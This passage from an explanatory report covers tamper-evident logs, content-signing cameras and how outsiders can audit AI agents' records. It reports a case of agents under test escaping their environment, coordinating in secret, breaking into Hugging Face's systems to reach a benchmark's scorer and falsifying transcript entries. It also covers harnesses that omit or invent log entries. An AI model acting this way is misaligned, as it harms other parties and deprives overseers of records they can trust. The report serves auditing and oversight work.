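*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *entry*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *entry*ᵢ is the text of the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. A clinic's log might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters to keep them readable:

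| Entry | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 Consultation begins | 4b1e |
| 2 | 09:10 Patient reports an allergy to penicillin | 9c07 |
| 3 | 09:31 Doctor prescribes penicillin | 27fd |

The patient has a severe reaction. That night, somebody at the clinic changes entry 2 to "Patient reports no allergies". A checker who recomputes the chain gets 4b1e for the first entry, which matches the log. For the second entry she gets e35a, but the log has 9c07. If the person who changed the entry had also replaced 9c07 with e35a, the second entry would pass and the third would fail, because 27fd depends on 9c07.

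But the clinic controls the log, so it can recompute every hash after the edit. It calculates a new hash for the third entry, b812, and stores the chain 4b1e, e35a, b812, which passes verification. An ordinary computer would recompute a million entries in seconds.

An *anchor*, a copy of the hash held by someone else, exposes the rewrite. Suppose the clinic sends its latest hash to its insurer at six every evening, and sent 27fd on the day of the consultation. The insurer learns nothing about the patient from the hash. When the dispute begins, the insurer asks for the log, recomputes the chain and gets b812. The clinic can't invent a false log that ends in 27fd, because it would have to find a different text with the same hash. The insurer therefore knows that the log has changed since six o'clock on the day of the consultation, but it would need an older copy to find out which entry changed.

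*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that checks whether an AI agent may carry out an action and records each decision in a hash chain. Kodathala acknowledges that if somebody with full access rewrites the entire log, only an external anchor will reveal it. The log's owner must also be unable to change the anchor. If a clinic's IT manager runs the server that stores the anchors, for example, she can change the log and the anchor together.

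### A log cut short

Deleting entries from the end of a log is easier than editing one in the middle. If the clinic removes entry 3, the remaining chain of 4b1e and 9c07 is still valid, because it is exactly what the log contained at 09:11. Each hash depends on earlier entries, not later ones, so nothing in entry 2 shows that another entry followed.

The insurer's hash, 27fd, would reveal the deletion because the shortened log ends in 9c07. But if the clinic removes the entry at 17:50, ten minutes before it sends the day's hash, the insurer receives 9c07 and will later confirm that the log is unchanged. An owner can alter anything written since the last anchor undetected, so longer intervals between anchors leave more of the log open to alteration.

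An intruder who breaks into the computer can exploit the same interval. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a log that protects what the computer wrote before the break-in. The computer seals each entry with a secret key, replaces that key with the key's hash and destroys the old key. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key. She can't compute the morning's keys from it, so she can't forge the morning's seals. A trusted outsider who holds the first key can recompute all the seals and check them. However, an owner who kept a copy of the first key can still forge seals. The design also doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, because by then the intruder can make the computer seal whatever she likes.

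### Merkle trees and trusted timestamps

To check a single entry against an anchor, the insurer would have to recompute the chain from that entry onwards, and the clinic would have to hand over every later entry. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four files, A to D, the software works as follows:

1. It hashes each file.
2. It hashes the pair of hashes for A and B, and the pair for C and D.
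3. It hashes those two results together to get a single value, the *root*, which the owner anchors.

To prove that file C was among the four, the owner gives the checker C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The checker recomputes the root from these and compares it with the anchor, without seeing the other three files. Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. For the 10,000 case files in the asylum example, a proof needs 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Crosby and Wallach (2009) applied such trees to tamper-evident logs, where they let an outsider check individual entries without reading the rest.

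An anchor shows when a record existed only if its holder kept an honest note of the date. A *trusted timestamp* gets the date from a specialist service. The owner sends the service a hash, and the service adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result as a certificate. But a dishonest service could put last year's date on today's document. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking certificates to one another, so that a false date would clash with the certificates issued around it. They aimed to stop anyone from back-dating or forward-dating a document, even with the service's collusion. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* later reported a collusion attack on the scheme and warned that a protocol can fail even when its cryptography is sound.

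A timestamp sets only a latest possible date for a record. If a hospital gets a certificate in June for a note it claims to have written in March, the certificate proves that the note existed in June, but somebody could have written it that morning. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that setting an earliest possible date requires a reference to an event nobody could have predicted. A kidnapper's photograph of a hostage with the day's newspaper works this way. A hash chain does something similar, since nobody can calculate an entry's hash before the previous entry exists. If the hospital anchors its log every evening, it must have added Tuesday's entries to the log between Monday's anchor and Tuesday's.

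### What each layer detects

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these mechanisms in a log for AI agents and measures what each one contributes. The log is designed to record every action an agent takes through other software, such as running a command or changing a database. Each entry includes what the model proposed, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed as a result. The recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them and posts a hash derived from the root to a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many separate computers, so it can serve as an anchor that no single party controls.

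Bindschaedler and colleagues generated an artificial log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions. Eight were spread through the log, and the other two were the last entry and the one before it. They then ran the verifier with different layers switched on:

| Tampering | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
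| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed the other 10% because that tampering changed the last entry, which no later hash depends on. It caught tampering with the second-to-last entry because one later hash still depended on that entry. The chain would catch an edit at a random position more than 90% of the time, since 9,999 of the 10,000 entries have a successor. But the last entry often matters most, because it may record what an agent did just before somebody shut it down.

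The Merkle trees closed this gap because the test log divides exactly into batches of 100, so the tree over the last 100 entries was already complete when the tampering took place. In a log that is still growing, up to 99 of the newest entries could be without a tree. The tampering in this test also left the surrounding hashes unchanged. An intruder who could rewrite the whole log could also rebuild the trees, just as the clinic rebuilt its chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that detecting that a log was cut short after a break-in requires a copy kept elsewhere.

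Only the anchor detected a *fork*, in which the owner keeps two versions of the log that are identical up to some point and then differ. A clinic could show its insurer a version in which the patient reported an allergy and show the regulator one in which she didn't. Each version is a valid chain, so neither reader would notice a problem from its own version. If the clinic has already anchored one version, the other won't match the anchor.

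Frequent anchoring can be cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event a second, batches of 100 give the owner 100 seconds to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed, and batches of 1,000 give about 17 minutes. The cost estimates depend on assumed fees, and the tests didn't compare the blockchain with other kinds of anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a timestamping service or a shared public log could be cheaper and simpler for parties who already agree on an auditor. A blockchain is more useful when the parties trust no common intermediary.

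None of these layers can detect an action that never reached the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. The owner may also delay anchoring on purpose, so somebody has to check that the anchors arrive on time.

### Erasing the contents without breaking the chain

A log that nobody can alter seems to conflict with privacy, which was the strongest reason to delete recordings. A patient may have a right to have her data erased, but removing her entry would break every later link in the chain.

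The usual solution is to keep the contents outside the chain. The clinic encrypts the text of entry 2 and stores it separately, and the chain contains only the text's hash. To erase the entry, the clinic deletes the encrypted text or destroys the key that unlocks it. The hash stays, so a checker can still recompute the whole chain. For example, when the retention period ends, Kodathala's system clears the encrypted contents, leaves every row in place and adds an entry recording the erasure.

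If the clinic destroys a short, predictable text but keeps its hash, the text is easy to guess, because anyone can hash "patient is HIV positive" and see whether the result matches. The clinic can prevent this by adding random characters to the text before hashing it, and destroying them along with the text. Destroying an entry's key may also not be enough. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can derive the entry's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the circumstances.

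After the contents of entry 2 are erased, an overseer can still confirm that the entry existed and came before entry 3, but she can no longer check a claim against what it recorded.

### Signing a picture inside the camera

Hashes and signatures protect a record only after someone applies them, so it makes sense to apply them as early as possible. Some cameras now sign a picture when they take it. Most of these cameras follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry project that draws on earlier work by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft.

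The camera attaches a *manifest* to the file, a signed set of statements about the picture's origin, its edits and any use of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to do this. The C2PA standard calls the whole package *content credentials* and each statement an "assertion", which it defines as a statement that somebody makes about the file.

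*New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the manual for Nikon's Z6III camera, describes how the camera adds signed details to pictures. The photographer applies for Nikon's authenticity service and connects the camera to it. The camera then downloads a digital certificate, which comes from a specialist vendor rather than Nikon. When the feature is on, the camera adds signed details to each picture, such as the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer.

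Someone who later receives the picture can run it through checking software, which should do four things:

1. It recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, to see whether the picture has changed.
2. It checks the signature against the certificate.
3. It checks that the certificate comes from an issuer on a list of trusted ones. C2PA (2025) describes its official list, which forms part of a programme for testing whether products conform to the standard.
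4. It checks that nobody has since revoked the certificate.

Even when all four succeed, the capture time may be wrong. Canon, which launched a similar system for news organisations in 2026, notes that this time comes from the camera's internal clock and may not match the actual time. Canon's system adds a timestamp from an outside authority, but this shows only that the picture existed by then.

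*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a picture remove its credentials. Missing credentials are therefore not a sign of forgery.

### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon introduced C2PA image signing for the Z6III on 27 August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his method. He photographed the words "Hacked by Horshack!" with a second Z6III that had no certificate, then moved the memory card to the camera with the certificate. That camera has a multiple exposure mode, which can overlay a new shot on a picture already on the card. Horshack left the lens cap on, so the new shot was black and only the old picture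 showed. The camera signed the result, and an online verification tool accepted it.

He then did the same with an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, converting it to Nikon's raw format, putting it on the card and having the camera sign it. The camera's cryptography worked as intended in both cases. The signatures were genuine and the files had not changed since signing, but the camera had signed pictures it never captured.

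PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reproduces an email in which Nikon told registered users that it had confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, so the credentials on pictures from that period "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Authentic pictures lost their proof along with the false ones, because nobody could tell them apart from the signatures.

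The revocation also had less effect than it should have. PetaPixel reported that the common checking tools checked for revoked certificates only if the user told them to, so they went on accepting Horshack's images. The images failed when he forced the check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), an April 2026 analysis of the C2PA standard, dates the revocation to November 2025 and reports that neither of two conforming validators flagged it. The standard makes this check optional to protect privacy, since looking up a certificate online can reveal that somebody is examining a picture. The same analysis found that an attacker could replace or alter the trusted timestamps in C2PA files without detection. Nikon's service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

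Manufacturers can make this kind of deception harder. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a test of whether the camera photographed a real three-dimensional subject or a flat image on a screen. That would help against a photo of a screen, but the pug was never in front of a lens, so a camera also has to keep files it didn't capture from reaching the signing step. Sony's service covers only still images, so an overseer who wants signed audio of a consultation or signed video of an arrest needs a different product.

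### A false note with a perfect seal

Suppose a clinic's software hashes the scribe's note with the invented aspirin allergy as soon as it appears, signs it, and anchors the hash with an insurer a minute later. After ten years, the hash will still match, the signature will verify and the anchor will confirm the date, even though the patient has no aspirin allergy.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, describes the same limit for logs of AI agents. A hash stored externally proves that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time, but not that the record is correct or that the software captured what really happened. Someone who controls the logging software could suppress the real message and store the hash of a harmless substitute instead. The limit also applies to photographs. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026),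 citing guidance from national cybersecurity agencies, notes that a legitimate signer can attach a misleading statement to a picture. In a spot-check, sealing the record has no effect on *s*, the share of the analysis's errors that the record repeats.

Sealing does prevent someone from adjusting the record later to match the analysis. Suppose 20% of the claims in the department's 10,000 summaries are wrong and the case files are always right. The overseer's sample of 60 claims should then include about 12 that don't match the files. If the files aren't sealed, a staff member who sees her list before she opens them can remove every mismatch by editing only those 12 or so files. She would then conclude that fewer than 4.9% of the claims are wrong. An AI system with permission to update the files could also hide mismatches without any intent to deceive, for example by "correcting" old files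 to agree with the new summaries.

A few steps in the right order prevent this:

1. Before the analysis starts, the department builds a Merkle tree over all the case files and lodges the root with an outside party.
2. When the analysis is finished, it lodges the hash of that too. Otherwise, staff could correct the 12 claims instead of the 12 files.
3. Only then does the overseer draw her sample.
4. For each claim, the department hands over the file with its 14 hashes, and she recomputes the root.

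A file that somebody changed after the first step will fail. A file that was wrong before the first step will pass.

The dates also provide limited evidence of independence. If the root predates the analysis, nobody can have copied the files from the analysis. The analysis may still contain material copied from the files, and both may rest on the same faulty transcript.

Sealing also helps with corrections. A doctor who finds the false allergy in a chained log cannot overwrite it, so she adds a correcting entry and both remain. If the clinic also seals each draft as the software produces it, an auditor who compares the drafts with the signed notes can tell whether anyone has since altered the drafts. Anchoring the log every evening also shows whether the doctor corrected the allergy the next morning or only after the patient's lawyer wrote to the clinic, which an ordinary file may not show.

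## Can an outsider check the record that an AI agent's own software writes?

An AI agent's log can be chained, signed and anchored like a clinic's log. But the program that writes the log also runs the agent, and usually nobody else records the same events.

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a *harness*, the software that passes messages to the model and carries out its requests. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. A run might go like this:

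1. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as opening a file or running a command.
2. The model replies with a comment ("I'll run the test first") and a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format to run the test.
3. The harness runs the test and sends the output back to the model.
4. The model asks for a change to the code, the harness makes it, and the exchange continues until the model reports that the test passes.

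At each step, the harness adds the comment, tool call or output to its log. Afterwards the company still has the changed code, but the log is usually its only record of how the agent produced it. If the test failed twice before it passed, or the agent also opened a file of customer addresses, probably no other system recorded it.

### One claim about emails, five states of evidence

In Zhao's example about this kind of log, a firm with an email agent claims that "a person approves every external email". According to Zhao, nobody can check the claim as worded, because it doesn't specify the period, what counts as approval or which records would settle it. A claim becomes *auditable* when four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor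 must also be able to obtain the records.

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends the email. An authorisation server, which the agent does not control, issues each approval as a *grant*. The auditor therefore needs the agent's own log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

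The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one of these emails broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such email, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao then takes the claim through five states of evidence:

| State | What the auditor finds | Result |
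|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and let it email any address | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | One email for which all three records agree on the recipient and attachment | This email complied, but the others remain unchecked |
| C | A delivered email that a user confirmed in the agent's chat window, with no grant in a complete server log | Contradicted |
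| D | An email with no grant in the agent's log, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have sent it from the same account |

The grant is missing in both C and D, but this counts as a violation only in C, where the server's log is complete and would include any grant. In D, somebody may have approved the email during the lost hour.

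The confirmation in C is not enough to support the claim. The agent's software recorded that somebody clicked a button under a user's name, but P-7 requires a grant from the server. The user may still have wanted to send the email, and none of the three records could show what the user understood when clicking.

Zhao made up the records to illustrate the method and has not tested it on a real agent.

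### Two histories, one log

The agent's log looks the same whether or not the agent sent an unapproved email without logging it. Zhao's proof compares two possible versions of March. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the second, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. A method that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so one that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable".

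Signing or anchoring the log doesn't help an outsider tell the two versions apart, because its entries are the same in both. The gateway's log does help, because *c* appears there only in the second version. Likewise, if only the agent's software records approvals, the same log could exist in a version of March in which nobody approved anything.

If the log of grants is complete, a single authenticated email can refute the claim, even if every other record is lost. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any email that broke the policy, and that evidence cannot come only from the audited party. Even the gateway's log is not enough if the agent can send messages another way, such as through a webmail site.

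These results depend on a simplified model. In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. An approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner, and a record described as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.

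Without the assumption that nobody invents entries, even more histories would fit the same log, so the log could still never support the claim. But an auditor could no longer treat an entry in the agent's log as proof that the agent sent that email, and would need the gateway to confirm violations too.

Independence is harder to secure in practice. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the authorisation server. This protects against a faulty agent or a careless development team, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm would need records from outside it, perhaps from the recipients' mail servers.

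### What agent software keeps

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for building or running agents, most of them coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept a log to which the software only adds entries, and one of these logs had a checksum, which the same software calculated. The other 13 kept no such log.

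A language model did this audit by reading the source code, and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no framework with a checkable record, and agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts. People reviewed only a sample of verdicts on other features and agreed with 26 of 33, so no person has checked the main result. The audit covers the software as released, but a company that uses one of these tools may route the tool's actions through its own gateway.

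Dai and colleagues then tested whether sealing a log with a hash chain ensures that it is accurate. They added a hash chain to Aider, one of the coding tools, and modified the tool to write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the logs were already false when they were sealed.

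Software can also leave gaps in its log without anyone tampering with it. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it cannot accept. In 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the log lacked tool calls that the model had made.

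The gap can matter even though the harness never carried out the rejected calls. If one of them was a request to delete a customer database, an investigator checking whether the model had ever tried to do that would find an orderly log with no sign of the attempt.

Such gaps were uncommon in the other tools. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with an outside record and found 33 that would mislead a reader, who could not identify them from the logs alone. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

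### How much can a careful reader tell from the log?

A skilled reader might spot a false log by its inconsistencies. To test this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses carry out 14 coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs.

Three AI models then read the logs, one run at a time. They also received the output of the failing test from before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. Each model had to describe the agent's steps, identify the fault and report whether anybody had altered the log, quoting the passages it relied on. Human volunteers did some of the same work on samples.

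A simple program traced each quotation to its source. It counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own comments. That is a generous standard, since it includes test output that the harness copied into its log. The models also labelled their own quotations, which shows how far they overestimated their evidence:

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations that were corroborated | Overestimate by the reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
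|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The logs clearly helped, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. The rates with the log may be somewhat too high, because other models graded the answers and human graders were stricter.

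But a reader can name the fault correctly and still be unable to confirm what the agent did. Only 16% to 22% of the models' quotations came from material written outside the harness, and all of those were from the test output and the code changes. These show what was wrong and how the code ended up, but the only record of what happened in between is the harness's log. The models' own labels didn't reliably reflect this, so an overseer can't rely on an AI reader to say which parts of its answer are well supported.

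For the last two columns, the researchers copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. The results therefore apply to careful tampering, and readers would probably detect clumsy edits more often.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 logs and somebody has carefully altered 10 of them. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 5 would flag about 5 of the 10, along with about 50 clean logs. Gemini would flag 8 or 9, but also more than 400 clean ones. The auditor would have to investigate every flagged log without a second record to compare it with.

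Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether Aider's logs were faithful, Sonnet 5 objected to 7 of the 14 logs that lacked a reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to honest logs more often (11 of 14) than to logs that lacked a reply (8 of 14). Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 logs with an invented sentence when asked this question, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

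### Comparing the log with a second writer's ledger

Both papers recommend a *second writer*, a party outside the audited system that keeps its own record of the same events. Zhao suggests that standards should require a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences, and that buyers who are told about "tamper-proof logs" should ask which record the agent does not write.

Dai and colleagues built a recorder for their coding agents that is separate from the harness, the software that runs the agent. Every harness has to exchange messages with the model and act on the computer, so the recorder records activity at those two points. It keeps a *ledger* of every request to the model, every reply, every program that starts and every file that changes. The harness cannot write to this ledger, which is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps it.

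A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. Suppose the ledger contains replies 1, 2 and 3 from the model, and the log contains replies 1, 3 and 4.

- Going from the ledger to the log, the program looks for each reply and cannot find reply 2. The harness left it out.
- Going from the log to the ledger, it finds no match for reply 4. The harness invented it or changed the wording of a real reply.

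Auditors would recognise these as tests for completeness and occurrence. The comparison needs a short set of rules for splitting each tool's log into items, and a list of exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately add, such as an error message. It doesn't require anyone to judge whether the log looks plausible.

The two checks found every omission and invention in the 28 runs in which Aider wrote false logs. They also detected 109 of 115 altered logs from runs with a different model. The false alarms in that second test were harder to assess because Dai and colleagues extended the exemptions after seeing the logs. The comparison flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs with only the exemptions named in advance, and one with the extended exemptions.

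They therefore set every rule in advance and ran the agents 84 more times with GPT-5.5. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check from log to ledger flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The check from ledger to log flagged 15, all because SWE-agent had really dropped tool calls. With no false alarms in 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. To make sure the rules weren't too lax, the researchers also compared clean logs with the ledgers of other runs, and the check flagged every one.

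In an adversarial test, a model that knew the rules found one kind of forgery that the standard check accepted. A stricter version of the check caught every attempt in a second round.

Giving the ledger to the AI readers helped far less than comparing it mechanically. On the main set of runs, their success at naming the fault changed by at most two percentage points. They were not asked to use the ledger to look for alterations, and they might have done better at that.

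### What the ledger misses

The ledger covers only events that cross one of its two boundaries. When a program finishes, the harness normally sends its output to the model, and the ledger records it there. But the last output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only the program's *exit code*, a number that indicates whether it succeeded. If the harness changes the wording of that last output, the comparison cannot detect it. This accounts for one of the two alterations missed in the final test. The check from log to ledger also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, because no outside party witnesses them.

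A harness could also give the model the same false information that it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing failed test results into passes before the model or the log received them. The record of messages then contained the same error as the log, and it misled an AI reader that had the ledger. The exit codes revealed the error in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change.

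A ledger can accurately record a false statement. If the model writes that it has checked every file, that entry proves only that the model wrote this. An outsider can check whether it opened the files in the other half of the ledger, which records activity on the computer.

The design also assumes that the operator, the party that runs the whole test environment, is honest, because an operator could rewrite the ledger and the log together. The company that provides the model may store its own copy of each exchange, which can serve as a further check on the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. But they checked only one provider, and its copies contain only what passed between the harness and the model.

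It is also unclear how well the method works for longer and messier jobs. A coding agent that runs for seven minutes in a closed environment has two boundaries that are easy to watch, but an agent that spends a week negotiating with suppliers would need separate records of its emails, phone calls and web forms. Storage is a smaller obstacle. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, although it took up 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers stored it.

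### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. No single record covered all of this, so investigators had to reconstruct the events from whatever records each company had.

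| Record | Who held it | Who or what read it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, three outside researchers and the AI model that the researchers used |
| Messages and files from the board | OpenAI | The same |
| Traces of the activity on OpenAI's network, and files left on an outside service | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff and advisers |
| Traces of the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Its staff and outside forensic specialists |

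OpenAI (2026) said in an update on 29 July that its advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what happened on its own network and Hugging Face's. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that forensic specialists were involved on Hugging Face's side.

The best corroboration came from comparing the two companies' records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored in an account on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Neither company had written the other's records, and such specific details are unlikely to match by chance.

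Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did on its systems, but not why. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the benchmark. The outside researchers later read the agents' reasoning and concluded that their main aim was to find out how the automatic scoring worked. This conclusion depends entirely on records from OpenAI. It also depends partly on an AI model's classification of 100 agents, which the researchers had no time to check in detail. The model classified the main aim as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' work for about 30.

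### What the outside researchers could check

The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe working from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

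At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took messages from the board and checked whether the set included the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were not in the set. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The researchers already had some of these.

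The researchers tested the larger collection by having an AI model trace 100 random messages. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely or certain author of six more, and failed to trace one. Dai and colleagues made the same check from ledger to log. If the model traced the messages correctly, one failure in 100 implies with 95% confidence that missing agents wrote less than about 4.7% of the messages. But some transcripts ended early or had lost activity when an agent's computer reset, so the researchers estimate they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

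In the other direction, counting messages from the transcripts gave about 110,000, far more than the board contained. The researchers think this count included duplicates and many messages that agents tried but failed to post. The board is therefore needed to tell whether an attempt shown in a transcript succeeded.

The agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so that the command or its output was not what it appeared to be. They wanted to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to detect. Zhao's assumption that the audited party never invents an entry would have been false here.

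The message board is also open to doubt because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but saw no attempt succeed. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but cannot rule it out.

The three researchers could not read all 1,300 such transcripts, so they read selected passages and gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding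 description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis, but are not confident that they would have caught them. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, which made spot-checking difficult.

OpenAI controlled the researchers' access throughout. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their published report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

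In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the provider's copies could have exposed a dishonest operator. In this case, OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, so it held both sets of records. Hugging Face could confirm what reached its own systems, but it had no record of what the agents wrote to each other inside OpenAI or how they reasoned.

METR now wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with broad access that includes the ability to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such access would have let the researchers choose their own transcripts and test their explanations on the main model. They still would not have had a record of the agents' messages kept outside OpenAI's control, because someone would have had to start keeping one before the agents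 ran.

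## What if an AI chooses which records are kept or found?

OpenAI selected the first transcripts it gave to the researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident, and those transcripts omitted most of the relevant activity. Even if every transcript was authentic, a random sample of them would have revealed nothing about the agents that OpenAI's search had missed.

The same limit applies to *AI-curated records*, which are records that an AI system has chosen to keep, rank, retrieve or show. Suppose a housing association claims that it repairs damp within 14 days. Tenants sent it 1,000 complaints about damp last year, and an AI system manages the archive. Complaints can drop out at three points:

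- Retention: the system deletes 200 of the complaints because it wrongly classes them as duplicates.
- Search: an overseer asks for complaints about damp. The system returns 500 of the remaining 800 and misses 300 in which tenants wrote "mould" or "wet walls".
- Presentation: an AI assistant shows her 20 of the 500 as typical examples.

The 20 complaints are genuine, and the association made all 20 repairs on time. It could still have been late with the other 980. The overseer can avoid relying on the assistant's selection by drawing her own random sample from the 500, and avoid relying on the search by sampling the whole archive. But she can't learn about the 200 deleted complaints from anything in the archive.

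Readers can easily overlook the selection an AI makes when it presents records, because they see a finished answer. An AI search engine retrieves many pages and cites some of them, but its answer doesn't show which ones it left out. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) had to replay its questions through the engines' programming interfaces to observe that step.

### How lawyers estimate what a search missed

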